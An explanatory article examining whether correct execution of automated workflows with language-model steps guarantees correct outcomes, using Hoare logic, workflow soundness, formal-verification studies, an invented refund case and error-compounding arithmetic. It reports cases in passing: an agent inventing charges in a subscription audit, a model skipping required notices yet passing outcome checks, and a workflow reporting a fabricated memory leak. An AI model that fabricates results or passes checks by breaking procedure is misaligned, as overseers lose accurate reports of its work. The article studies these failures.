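# Whether correct process execution guarantees correct outcomes when a workflow includes model reasoning

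## Workflows with a model step, and what counts as correct

An automated workflow is a defined set of steps, with rules for their order and for the data that passes between them. Companies use workflows to handle invoices, insurance claims and customer complaints, and many now give one or more steps to a language model, which can read a message or apply a written policy to a case. The result of such a workflow may be wrong even if every step runs as it should. Correct execution guarantees a correct outcome only where someone can establish, by proof or by a check, that each step's own result is right. Steps that consist of a judgement often have no such check.

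### What an engine does, and what a model step changes

The *Terminology & Glossary* (1999) of the Workflow Management Coalition, an industry body, defines a workflow as the automation of a business process in which documents, information or tasks pass between participants under procedural rules. The software that runs it, called a workflow engine, determines which step comes next, starts that step when its conditions hold, and keeps a record. A run is complete once it meets its completion conditions, which are logical expressions that the engine can evaluate. The engine "generally will never see" application data, the glossary's term for data that belongs to the programs behind the steps, so a run can be complete even if the work is wrong.

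Engines also handle failure. In Step Functions, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) workflow engine, a step that reports an error stops the whole run by default. The designer can instead add a fallback step or a retry rule, which by default makes three more attempts with a growing wait between them. AWS's *Handling errors in Step Functions workflows* lists the errors that can trigger either one, including timeouts, missing permissions and exceptions in a step's code. Retries and fallbacks start only when the engine or the step reports an error whose name matches the rule. A wrong answer in the right format produces no such error, so it triggers neither.

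This gap is smaller than it sounds for steps in ordinary code, because a programmer can test the code beforehand and expect it to behave the same way afterwards. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) describes business workflows as systems that engineers have made almost deterministic through approval rules, validation checks and separation of duties. In effect, the current state determines the next one. A model step (one whose output comes from a language model's reasoning and not from fixed code) makes the workflow less deterministic. The model usually samples its output from a probability distribution, so the same case can take a different branch on a different day.

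Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, divide steps by what correctness requires of them. Looping, branching and sequencing are correct if the program executes them exactly as specified. For understanding a text or making a judgement call, they argue, the correct output is underdetermined. They therefore propose keeping the control flow in ordinary code and calling the model only where a task needs reasoning. This secures the order of the steps but does not ensure that the model's judgements are correct. "Underdetermined" also seems slightly inaccurate for much office work. A refund policy usually does determine whether a given customer gets money back, but running the step does not show whether the model reached that answer. Removing randomness would not solve this problem, because a model that always gave the same output for the same email could misread that email every time.

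Temporal (2025), a company whose engine many developers of AI agents use, explains that only the orchestration code has to be deterministic, while model calls can return anything. The engine records each model decision in an event history. After a crash, it replays that history without calling the model again, so "whatever your LLM decides to do gets executed reliably". This is useful for long processes, and the company's documentation, *Durable AI*, describes workflows that survive a network failure or a wait of several days for a person's approval. However, the replay preserves the model's decisions whether they are good or bad.

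In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) analysed 6,003 public workflows for n8n, an open-source automation platform. In 68% of them, model output could reach an external action, such as sending an email or writing to a database, without human approval. They detected an approval step on the path in only 2.8%. In 684 of the workflows, they could trace error handling to a model's output.

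Much of the processing that designers place after a model step deals with format. In one workflow that Tang and colleagues studied, a model extracts the fields of an invoice, and code then repairs the formatting, removes duplicates and compares the invoice with existing records. Ambiguous cases go to a person. Tang and colleagues note that these steps do not fully validate the result against the original invoice, so a misread amount that looks plausible could still pass. They studied workflow designs, many of them probably tutorials or demonstrations, so their evidence cannot show how often such workflows fail in use.

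### An invented refund workflow

The shop, policy and customer in this example are invented. The shop refunds any item that a customer returns within 30 days of delivery, except clearance items, which it refunds only if they are faulty or the shop sent the wrong size. A refund covers the price, plus the delivery charge if the shop was at fault. In this example, no law gives the customer more than this.

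A customer writes that the jacket from order 4471 is too small and asks for her money back. According to the order record, it was a clearance jacket that cost $60 plus $5 for delivery. She ordered a medium, and the shop sent one.

| Step | Carried out by | Output in this run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the customer's email | Code | Text of the message |
| 2. Extract the order number and reason | Language model | 4471; jacket too small |
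| 3. Decide eligibility under the policy | Language model | Eligible: yes; ground: wrong size sent |
| 4. Compute the amount | Code | $65 |
| 5. Pay | Code | Payment accepted |
| 6. Notify the customer | Code | Confirmation sent |

Step 3 had the email, the policy and the order record as input. The model treated a jacket that did not fit as one sent in the wrong size, so it applied an exception meant for the shop's packing mistakes. The right answer was a refusal, so the shop paid $65 it did not owe.

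Nothing in the run detects this error. Step 3 outputs "yes" in a field that accepts yes or no, and the engine branches on that field without checking the policy text. Step 4 then correctly computes the amount the policy prescribes for a shop error, including the delivery charge. Every step finishes and the engine marks the run complete. This is a silent failure, meaning a wrong result that no error signal reveals.

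Pal and Bhattacharya cite a similar real case. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot gave a customer wrong guidance about bereavement fares, and a tribunal later found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The chatbot made the same kind of error, misstating the company's own rule in a well-formed answer, although it was not a six-step workflow.

### Correct execution and correct outcome

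Execution is correct when every step ran, in a permitted order, with well-formed inputs and outputs and no unhandled error. An outcome is correct when the actual result is what the facts and applicable rules require. An auditor can check the execution using a full record of the run and the workflow's definition, but to check the outcome, the auditor also needs to know what the shop put in the box and what the policy means.

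Correct execution could also be defined to include correct judgement. Step 3 would then not have executed correctly, since its instruction was to apply the policy and it failed to. Under this definition the guarantee holds by definition, but an engine could not report that a run had executed correctly without already having the right answer. The narrower definition, which leaves out judgement, fits what engines record.

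With the narrower definition, all four combinations can occur in the refund workflow.

| | Outcome right | Outcome wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Execution right** | A customer ordered a medium clearance jacket and received a small. Step 3 applies the exception and the shop pays. | The run above: all six steps finish and the shop pays $65 it does not owe. |
| **Execution wrong** | A routing bug skips step 3, and the workflow pays a customer who happens to be entitled to the money. | The payment service times out, no rule handles the error, and an entitled customer gets nothing. |

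*CXBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for AI agents in regulated customer service, includes an insurance example of the lower left cell. A model drafted a request to review a possible total loss and recorded the notices that the procedure requires. It then made a corrected draft without properly carrying the notices over, and submitted the review. The submitted fields matched what the task required, so the run passed on outcome but failed both of the benchmark's process checks. A corrupt success is a correct end state that a system reaches by breaking a required procedure.

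*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for the upper right cell. It ran each of eight model configurations once on 206 email and calendar tasks. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its 1,170 tool calls completed without an observed failure. The test setup did not fully support 54 of the tasks, for instance because it lacked a required tool. This does not seem to explain the low pass rate, because the rate on the other 152 tasks was even lower, at 28.3%.

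The gap is wide, but newer models have overtaken the ones in the study, and these were agents that chose their own steps. Tool calls that return without failure are also far from enough for correct execution. An agent that stops halfway through a task can have no failed calls and still have skipped steps, so some of these failures belong in the bottom row of the table.

### Specification, contract, trace and test oracle

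A specification is the written statement of what a step or workflow must do. For step 3, it is the instruction to the model together with the policy text. Engineers check whether a product meets its specification (verification) and, separately, whether the specification is what people want (validation). The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) uses "verification" to mean proving that software corresponds to what its makers specified. For AI systems, the US standards institute NIST takes its definition of validation from the quality standard ISO 9000, which calls for objective evidence that a product fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use.

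The jacket error is a failure of verification, because the instruction contained the right exception and the output did not follow it. Suppose instead that the instruction's writer had shortened the policy to "clearance items are not refundable". A model that followed this exactly would refuse a refund to a customer whose jacket arrived with a broken zip. The step would meet its specification, but the customer would not get the money the shop owed her. Even thorough checks of outputs against the instruction would not catch this error.

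A contract gives a step a precondition, which must hold before the step starts, and a postcondition, which the step must make true. The Workflow Management Coalition uses both terms for expressions that the engine evaluates to decide whether a step may start and whether it has finished. For step 3, the precondition might be that the order exists. The postcondition might be that the answer is yes or no and names a clause that appears in the policy. Code can check this postcondition, and the jacket run satisfies it. But the shop wants a stronger postcondition, that the answer is the one the policy requires in this case. If code could check that for every email, the shop would have little need for the model.

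The same limit applies to formal verification in *Lean4Agent* (2026), which expresses the contracts of model steps in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It has to assume, as an axiom, that the model does what its instruction specifies if the precondition holds. Proofs about such a workflow are only as reliable as that assumption.

Weaker postconditions are still worth having. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) describes controlled runs of two software-maintenance workflows with individual guards switched off. Without its postcondition, a workflow for diagnosing memory failures inferred a root cause from an empty payload and reported a fabricated memory leak. The other workflow pursued a file that did not exist. Both missing guards checked something code can establish, such as whether there is any data to reason from. Such guards cannot check whether a diagnosis based on good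 data is correct.

A trace is the recorded sequence of events, inputs and outputs from one run. A full trace of the jacket run contains the email, the order record, the policy and the model's answer, which is all a person needs to find the mistake. The trace does not identify the mistake, so a person or another program has to compare the answer with the rest.

A test oracle is any means of deciding whether a given output is right. Oracles often check only part of what makes an output right. For example, Singh and colleagues point out that checking that an email folder exists does not show that it contains the right messages. Tang and colleagues expect that an oracle for the content of a model's answer will usually need external ground truth, knowledge of the task or human judgement.

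In the refund workflow, a clerk who knows the policy and looks up the order can serve as an oracle, though a fallible one. A single line of code can do the same for one clause of the policy by comparing the size the customer ordered with the size the shop sent. That check would have stopped the $65 payment, and if the order record is accurate, it correctly determines whether the sizes match, whatever the model answered. It doesn't help when a customer writes that the zip sticks a little, because the shop has to decide whether that counts as faulty.

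## The argument from correct steps to a correct outcome

Someone who trusts a workflow because each of its steps works is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. Each step meets its contract. If its precondition holds when it starts, its postcondition holds when it finishes.
2. Each step's postcondition supplies the precondition of the next step.
3. The environment behaves as the contracts assume. For example, the records are accurate and the payment service pays the right account.
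4. The final postcondition is what people want.

If all four premises hold, and the first step's precondition holds at the start, any run that finishes has a correct outcome. The argument is valid, so doubting its conclusion requires doubting a premise. In a workflow with a model step, the weakest premise is usually the first, because nobody can prove in advance that a model's judgement will be right.

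### Why the argument is valid

The logic dates from 1969, when the computer scientist Tony Hoare published a system for proving programs correct. Its basic statement is a triple, {P} S {Q}. It means that if condition P holds before program S runs, and S finishes, then condition Q holds afterwards. A rule for sequencing joins two triples into one:

From {P} S₁ {Q} and {Q} S₂ {R}, infer {P} S₁; S₂ {R}.

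The rule works because S₂ starts in the state where S₁ finishes. If P holds and both steps run to the end, the first triple guarantees Q in that state, and the second triple then guarantees R. Repeating the rule covers a workflow of any length, and Hoare logic has further rules for branches and loops. The condition one step establishes only has to imply the condition the next step needs, so a step that establishes "order 4471 exists and arrived 12 days ago" can come before a step that only needs the order to exist.

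The triple applies only if S finishes, so it does not cover a run that hangs or crashes. An engine's record of a completed run shows that every step did finish, in order. But the rest of the argument depends on the triples themselves, which the record does not supply.

For the refund workflow, the argument needs the postconditions below. Each step may rely on the ones before it.

| Step | Postcondition the argument needs | In the jacket run |
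|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the email | The text is what the customer wrote | Held |
| 2. Extract order number and reason | Both match the message | Held |
| 3. Decide eligibility | The answer and its ground are the ones the policy requires | Failed |
| 4. Compute the amount | It is what the policy prescribes for that answer and ground | Held |
| 5. Pay | The customer has received that amount once | Held |
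| 6. Notify | The customer has a message confirming the payment | Held |

If all six had held, the customer would have received exactly what the policy grants. Step 3 did not meet its contract, so the argument does not apply to this run.

The shop could instead give step 3 the weaker contract that code can check. The jacket run satisfies that contract, so premise 1 is true. But the workflow as a whole now guarantees only that the shop pays whatever the policy prescribes for the ground that step 3 named, even if that ground is wrong. The shop still lost $65 under this guarantee. Nobody wants that outcome, so the argument now fails at premise 4 instead of premise 1.

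### What designers can prove before a run

Designers can prove a good deal about the order of steps without running anything. In the 1990s Wil van der Aalst, a computer scientist who studies business processes, defined a test for workflows drawn as Petri nets, which are diagrams where tokens move from place to place as steps occur. A workflow net has one start place and one end place, and every step lies on a path between them. The net is sound if it meets three conditions:

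- From every state that a run can reach, the run can still finish.
- When a token arrives in the end place, no tokens remain anywhere else.
- Every step can occur in at least one run.

Suppose the designer of the refund workflow adds a branch for refusals but does not connect it to the notification step. Refused cases would get stuck, which breaks the first condition. If the workflow ran payment and notification in parallel and closed as soon as the notification went out, a payment might still be pending, which breaks the second. A step on a branch that no case can enter breaks the third.

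A sound design does not prevent the jacket error. A workflow net represents the eligibility decision as a choice between two exits. Soundness means that the workflow finishes properly whichever exit it takes, but the net does not specify which exit the policy requires in a given case.

Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, apply similar checks to the workflow graphs that developers write in four agent frameworks, including LangGraph and Google ADK. Their tool extracts the graph automatically and runs six checks. It looks for:

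- exits that no path reaches
- steps from which no path leads to an exit
- dead ends
- routing steps with an unconditional branch
- graphs without a human approval step
- tool steps that do not declare their tools

A stricter version of the approval check tests whether every path to a sensitive tool passes through a person. The checker also handles rules about order, such as requiring a review between two sensitive actions. It turns each rule into a small state machine, then searches all combinations of graph position and machine state for a path that breaks the rule.

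Xavier and colleagues use an email agent as their motivating example. A developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority messages and forgets to connect it to the sending step, so those messages silently halt. A test using only urgent messages would miss the defect, but the graph check finds it and prints the path to it. Of the 18 workflows they built as a benchmark, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule requiring human approval. They present these rates as a measure of what the tool can detect, not as an estimate of how common such defects are in production.

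Xavier and colleagues leave checks on the truth of model output out of scope, and the graph could not support them anyway. It represents a model step as a node with a type label and connections. If the shop replaced its model with one that always answered "yes", the graph and the result of every check would stay the same.

### Lean4Agent and its assumption about the model

*Lean4Agent* also states what each model step should achieve. It has three layers. Layer 1 checks structure, much as a compiler does. In one faulty workflow, several model calls run in parallel and a later step merges their results, but nothing carries the results out of the parallel branches, so the merging step would try to read variables that do not exist there.

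In Layer 2, a language model writes a precondition and a postcondition for every step from its plain-language instruction. Layer 2 then proves in Lean that earlier steps establish whatever later steps need, which is a formal version of premise 2. The researchers checked 1,460 of these conditions by hand and found 36 wrong, nearly all too permissive. Correcting them changed no workflow's result.

The defects that Layer 2 finds can be easy for a person to overlook. In one software workflow, the instruction for verifying a repair referred to evidence from the repair. But each step ran without access to the earlier conversation, so the workflow would have run the verification step without the full evidence.

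Because Layer 2 works before any run exists, its proofs rest on the axiom about the model mentioned earlier, which *Lean4Agent* calls LLMExec. Its exact wording is that whenever a step's precondition holds, executing the step can produce a result that satisfies its postcondition. In symbols, where vᵢ is a step, Π is the context before it, Π′ is the context after it, and ⊨ means "satisfies":

∀i ∀Π: Π ⊨ preᵢ ⇒ ∃Π′ (Π′ = LLM(vᵢ, Π) and Π′ ⊨ postᵢ)

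The word "can" makes this weaker than a Hoare triple, which covers every execution that finishes. A model that samples its answers and decides the jacket case correctly one time in ten satisfies LLMExec for that case. Chaining such steps proves only that a correct run is possible. Proving that every run is correct would require replacing "can" with "will", which restates premise 1. *Lean4Agent* supports the assumption by citing earlier findings that models typically do short tasks well. Those findings are a reasonable basis for designing a workflow, but they describe how often models succeed and don't guarantee that every run is correct.

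Layer 3 checks whether the postconditions held in a recorded run. Lean or ordinary code can check most of them, but 158 of the 1,460 conditions need a language model as judge, such as whether a run contains enough evidence that a repair is comprehensive. In one run of a workflow that had passed Layer 2, GPT-5.2 fixed a surface symptom of a bug in Django, a web framework. The verification step accepted the fix although tests were still failing, and Layer 3 located the failure at that step.

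To test whether Layer 2 is useful, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write candidate workflows for two kinds of task. For each kind, they randomly chose three workflows that passed Layer 2 and three that failed it. The software tasks were 50 problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues. Each problem would typically take an engineer more than an hour. The reading tasks were 100 multiple-choice questions from ELAIP-Bench, which covers recent AI papers. Five models, released between December 2025 and April 2026, ran the workflows. The table gives the average share of tasks that each model got right.

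| Model | Software: workflow passed | Software: workflow failed | Reading: workflow passed | Reading: workflow failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.67% | 50.00% | 32.00% | 20.33% |
| GLM-5 | 58.00% | 50.67% | 37.33% | 25.00% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.33% | 46.00% | 36.00% | 28.33% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.00% | 32.67% | 35.67% | 27.33% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 49.33% | 38.00% | 42.00% | 36.67% |
| Average | 58.27% | 43.47% | 36.60% | 27.53% |

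Verification produced an average gain of 14.80 percentage points on software (95% confidence interval 10.00 to 19.60) and 9.07 points on reading (5.66 to 13.07). The sample is small, with three workflows on each side, and the two groups might differ in other ways. A repair experiment strengthens the case. Layer 2 had found that the steps in one failing software workflow lacked access to earlier context. After the researchers gave them that access, the workflow passed, and GPT-5.2's score on it rose from 52% to 62%.

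Even so, models following verified workflows left about 42% of the software problems unsolved and got about 63% of the reading questions wrong. Stronger models have appeared since and would probably do better, but the proofs would not change because Layer 2 does not depend on which model runs the workflow. The same three proofs cover GPT-5.2 at 62.67% and Qwen at 49.33%.

### The same gap in other formal work

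*GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) describes a workflow system from the company MedFlow whose diagrams show which steps can be formally verified. The designer places each step in a lane, such as runtime, external system, AI or human. Only steps in lanes meant for formal reasoning can belong to the "verified core", where a proof checker must accept a workflow's contracts before the workflow enters the shared library. The engine records the result of an AI step as an assumption, which the designer can have checked at run time. Any proof about the rest of the workflow therefore depends on that assumption being true. The verified core was still under development when the paper came out, so Morris and colleagues could not report whether it improves results.

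*Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) studies processes that several autonomous agents carry out together. An agent's strategy is a rule that picks its next action based on the history so far. The strategy enforces a goal if it reaches the goal whatever the environment does within the process rules, provided that the other agents choose from an assumed set of strategies. The paper uses the fact that this is equivalent to an unconditional guarantee that, if the other agents behave as assumed, the agent reaches its goal.

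In the paper's example, a traveller files an expense claim as either customer-facing or internal. The traveller assumes that the expense handler approves well-documented customer-facing claims and returns poorly documented ones, while the manager denies every internal claim. Under these assumptions, the traveller can guarantee approval only by always choosing the customer-facing route. If the handler misjudges a well-documented claim and rejects it, the implication from the assumptions to approval is still true, because the assumption about the handler is false, but the traveller gets no money.

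The example also leaves out the hardest part of the handler's job, which is judging whether the documentation is good. In De Giacomo and colleagues' model, every agent observes the full history, including whether the documentation is good. A language model in the handler's place would have to judge this from receipts and emails.

### Does a model step meet its contract?

Premise 1 covers every case in which a step's precondition holds, so one wrong answer in such a case refutes it for that step. Late-2026 models still give many wrong answers, though how many depends heavily on the task.

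A step can fail because the model does not know something and answers anyway. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures this with factual questions from fields such as business, law and health. Claude Fable 5.2, the highest scorer, answered 79% correctly at its maximum effort setting. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it did not answer correctly. For two Gemini 4 models at certain effort settings, that share was only 4%, because they mostly declined or gave a partial answer instead.

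A model that declines to answer can be useful in a workflow, because the engine can send the case to a person. The refund workflow doesn't allow this, because step 3 accepts only yes or no. However, the benchmark is only indirect evidence about such a step, because it tests recall, whereas the model in step 3 is given the policy and the order record.

Models can also make mistakes even when they have the relevant evidence. In *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025) gave ten language models descriptions of four business processes and asked for a formal model of each. Some descriptions were deliberately unusual. In one, a sales process began with the order confirmation and ended with the customer's first inquiry. In others, the researchers had shuffled the names of the activities. They measured whether the output resembled the process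 in the description or the standard process that was probably in the model's training data.

With an ordinary prompt, the output clearly reverted to the standard process in 27 of 80 attempts on altered text descriptions, and in 20 of 80 when the input was a summary of an event log. An explicit instruction to ignore background knowledge reduced these counts to 13 and 10. The reverted outputs could look well-formed and plausible, so a format check would not have caught them.

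These models were from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may follow unusual evidence more faithfully. The mechanism still matters for office work because companies often need a model to apply a rule that differs from the usual one, such as the invented shop's clearance policy. Many shops refund clothes that don't fit, and a model that relied on this general pattern could make the jacket error even with the right policy in its input.

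For larger pieces of work, the research group Epoch AI has tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026 the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the points on the grading scheme, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report. Epoch also tested the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, along with four other models. None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

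Such tasks are much harder than a yes-or-no decision about a refund, which a leading model probably gets right in the great majority of cases. That may well be good enough for the shop, but it does not make premise 1 true, because a contract that holds in most cases does not support a proof about all of them. Small error rates also add up over several steps.

### The other three premises

Tools check premise 2, that each step supplies what the next one needs, better than they check the other premises. It is also false surprisingly often. In *Lean4Agent*, 21 of the 40 workflows for reading tasks failed Layer 2. Only 8 still failed when the researchers switched off the conditions that concern the workflow as a whole, so a reviewer who checked one step at a time could have missed the other 13.

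Morris and colleagues offer evidence on premise 3, about the environment. They ran an early prototype of GraphFlow, without any proofs, at three clinics during 2025. Of 8,728 runs, 255 ended in an error. Nearly all the errors came from outside systems, such as when a clinician lacked permission to place orders in a department or someone had deleted a patient record. At the clinic that belonged to a larger organisation, 11% of runs failed, compared with 1% at the clinic with the most runs.

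These failures were visible. The prototype counted a run as complete once the health-record system had created the order, so its completion rate of 97.08% does not measure how many orders were right for the patient. Morris and colleagues also list a less visible failure, in which stale or incorrect data "can drive correct execution over incorrect facts". In the refund workflow, this would happen if a warehouse worker packed a small jacket but scanned the label of a medium one. The order record would show a medium, and step 3 would correctly refuse the refund based on that record, even though the customer's claim was valid.

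Premise 4 concerns the gap between the specification and what people want. Specifications often leave out things that seem too obvious to write down. For example, the contract for step 5 requires that the customer receive the amount once, but a designer could easily omit "once". If the payment service then pays but its reply gets lost, the engine's retry rule sends the payment again. The shop has now paid twice, but the shorter contract still holds because the customer has received the right amount.

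A proof checker cannot find an omission like this because it checks only against the contract. Morris and colleagues therefore rely on people to confirm that contracts are right for the domain. They warn that a bad contract can yield "verified" behaviour that is wrong.

Some of what people want is also hard to write as a contract at all. In the travel-expense example, De Giacomo and colleagues require only that the manager reach a decision, because they trust the manager to decide better using informal knowledge. An organisation that replaces the manager with a model inherits this specification, which any decision the model makes would satisfy.

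### Randomness, and the errors of people and code

Morris and colleagues write that determinism makes runs easier to reproduce and debug but does not by itself imply that the result is right, since a model can repeat a misreading too. They therefore reject an argument that some engineers might make, that randomness is to blame and that if the model always gave the same answer to the same input, its steps would behave like code and the premises would hold.

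Repeatability lets a developer replay a failed case, change the instruction and confirm that the new version gets it right. It also means that one test is enough to show what the output for a given input will always be. But customers rarely send the same email twice, and a correct answer to one wording doesn't guarantee a correct answer to another.

Wrong answers also don't always come from random variation in sampling. The errors that Kourani and colleagues counted all leaned towards the standard process. Taking a majority vote over several runs would probably not remove errors with a consistent cause. Some variation can even help, because a workflow can run step 3 five times and send the case to a person if the answers differ. This check doesn't work if the model always gives the same answer.

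Randomness affects the formal argument in one place. A repeatable model has only one possible output for each input, so the "can" in LLMExec becomes "will". Proofs in Layer 2 would then show that the run will succeed, but only under a much stronger assumption, and fixing the output does not show that this assumption is true.

A more serious objection is that people and ordinary software also make mistakes, so a workflow in which a clerk decided step 3 would not guarantee a correct outcome either. This is true, and it is consistent with the formal work. Morris and colleagues include both human and AI decisions among the assumptions, and De Giacomo and colleagues point out that their definitions apply equally to human agents. Organisations have always run processes that don't guarantee correct outcomes, and many of those processes work well.

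Different kinds of steps vary in how far anyone can specify, reproduce and bound their errors. Step 4 of the refund workflow is ordinary code with a rule that fits in a few lines. It should refund the price, plus delivery if the shop was at fault, and any other amount is an error. If the code makes an error, the same input will normally reproduce it. The rule has so few branches that a programmer can test each one, or prove the code correct, and the shop can then rely on it for orders that nobody has tested.

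Step 3 offers much less, because the only full statement of what it should do is the policy, and whether the model applied the policy correctly is what's in question. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani et al., 2026) describes the general problem as "functional uncertainty that is difficult to test and debug". The shop can still estimate an error rate from past cases, but this rough bound depends on next month's emails resembling last month's.

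A clerk is more like the model than the code in that nobody can fully specify her judgement and her employer knows her reliability only from experience. But in a shop with ten clerks, each interprets the clearance policy herself, and some get it right. A single model that decides every case applies one interpretation to all similar emails, so a misreading can affect many customers before anyone notices.

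A model's past performance on routine cases can also be a poor guide to its performance on unusual ones. In Kourani and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of ten models on standard processes when given an ordinary prompt and text descriptions. Its average similarity to the correct model was 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. On the shuffled processes, its average was 0.11. A company that had tested it only on typical processes would have had good evidence of its accuracy on those, but almost none about the unusual ones.

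## How errors combine across steps

Even without proof that a model step always meets its contract, a company can estimate how often it does. It can then use each step's probability of being right to calculate how likely the whole chain is to produce a correct outcome.

### The product rule

Let Cᵢ mean that step i is right. If a chain needs all n of its steps, its chance of success is

P(C₁) × P(C₂ | C₁) × P(C₃ | C₁, C₂) × … × P(Cₙ | C₁, …, Cₙ₋₁)

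where the bar means "given that". This formula holds for any chain. If errors are also independent, so that success at one step doesn't change the chances at the next, each factor is just that step's own accuracy pᵢ. The chance of success is then p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, or pⁿ if all steps have the same accuracy p.

Twenty steps at 95% each therefore all go right only about 36% of the time, and fifty steps at 99% about 61%.

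| Accuracy of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

Well-tested code rarely fails, so code steps barely lower a workflow's chance of being correct. Only two of the refund workflow's six steps use a model, so if each of those is right 99% of the time, both are right in about 98% of cases. Qi and colleagues propose keeping control flow in code, and this calculation supports them, because every branching decision left to a model adds another chance of error. Their computer-operating agent, which ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 under program control, completed 86.8% of tasks on the OSWorld benchmark within 15 steps. The same model's leaderboard score was 72.1% with up to 100 steps, although the two systems may differ in other ways.

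Checks can also make a correct outcome more likely. Suppose that each step has a check that catches 80% of errors, and that the model then redoes the step correctly. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that a 20-step chain is correct rises from 36% to about 82%. If each new attempt is right only 95% of the time and goes through the same check, the chance is still 81%. The 81% figure assumes that attempts fail independently, so it does not apply when the model misreads something the same way on every attempt.

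Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about long workflows from the rule. Qi and colleagues argue that a stronger model makes fewer errors per step but cannot stop them from compounding. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate that a chain's chance of success falls to s after ln s / ln p steps, where p is the accuracy of each step. For a 50% chance, this gives about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Raising accuracy by less than one percentage point, from 99% to 99.9%, therefore allows a workflow ten times as long. The formula assumes that accuracy is constant and independent across steps and that no error gets corrected.

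### Masked, corrected and amplified errors

The product rule gives the chance that every step is right, but an outcome can be right even if a step was wrong. In the refund workflow, step 2 extracts the customer's reason from her email. Step 3 reads the email too, so the workflow might mask a wrong reason from step 2, meaning that the error has no effect.

A later step can also correct an error. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied teams of open-weight models that debated questions over several rounds. Of 500 debates that ended with the right answer, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates. The models failed to recover from an error in 94% of the failed debates but only 37% of the successful ones.

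Other errors grow as the workflow continues. Suppose the shop adds a step in which a model sorts incoming emails, and the model labels a refund request as spam. The request goes down another branch and never reaches step 3, however reliable that step is. Such growth increases the damage and the work needed to repair it, but it does not lower the figure from the product rule, which already counts any single error as a failure.

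*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent auditing subscriptions across several applications. At step 14, it skipped seven real automatic payments and invented charges instead. Fifty steps later, the false figures were in both a saved memo and a draft post. Editing the post would not have corrected the memo or found the skipped payments.

### Errors with a shared cause

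Steps in the same run often fail for the same reason, such as a confusing email that several of them rely on. This can make a fully correct run more likely than the product rule predicts. Suppose every step is right in the nine cases out of ten that are easy, but each step is right only half the time in the tenth. Average accuracy per step is 95%, as before. But a 20-step chain now succeeds in about 90% of cases, compared with 36% for independent errors, because the errors are concentrated in a few runs, where a single error would have been enough to cause failure.

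Real processes show a milder version of this. Pal and Bhattacharya built a simple simulated agent from a company's purchasing records. It chose the most common next step and passed uncertain or risky decisions to a person. Under the product rule, 40.4% of cases at one setting would have finished without a wrong step, but 49.6% did. Once a case was on a routine path, its later steps tended to be right as well.

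Errors are also more likely right after other errors. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people label the steps of real agent runs. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of the difference is probably because hard tasks produce many errors, though the researchers also traced many later mistakes to earlier ones.

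The software figures imply that about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, a run of average length in that domain (28 steps) would have a 25% chance of containing no errors. With the observed clustering, the chance is about 43%.

Correlation has the opposite effect on voting, where it reduces the benefit of extra votes. If three models answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time (72.9% for all three and 24.3% for exactly two). If the three always give the same answer, the majority is right 90% of the time and the extra votes add nothing. Voting would not help in the example with easy and hard cases either. The easy cases don't need it, and on the hard ones, where each vote is right 50% of the time, the majority is too.

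Models from different companies often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models in general. Replacing a model with a more accurate one may therefore reduce errors while making the remaining ones harder to catch by comparing models' answers.

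*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models in the vote probably account for some of the shortfall, but models that missed a question also picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% of questions the vote failed even though at least one model had the correct answer.

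A better selection method can recover some of those answers. In *Designing Agentic AI Workflow Portfolios under Imperfect Selection and Compute Cost*, Abdolmaleki, Jasin and Wang (2026) ran several different workflows on the same task and used a selector to pick one result. On customer-service tasks, this raised accuracy from 43.6% for the best initial single workflow to 50.3%. They warn that each additional wrong result could also mislead the selector. Giving models better evidence can help more than adding models. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, letting the models look up documents cut failures on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, while going from three models to seven had no significant effect.

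### Success on every run

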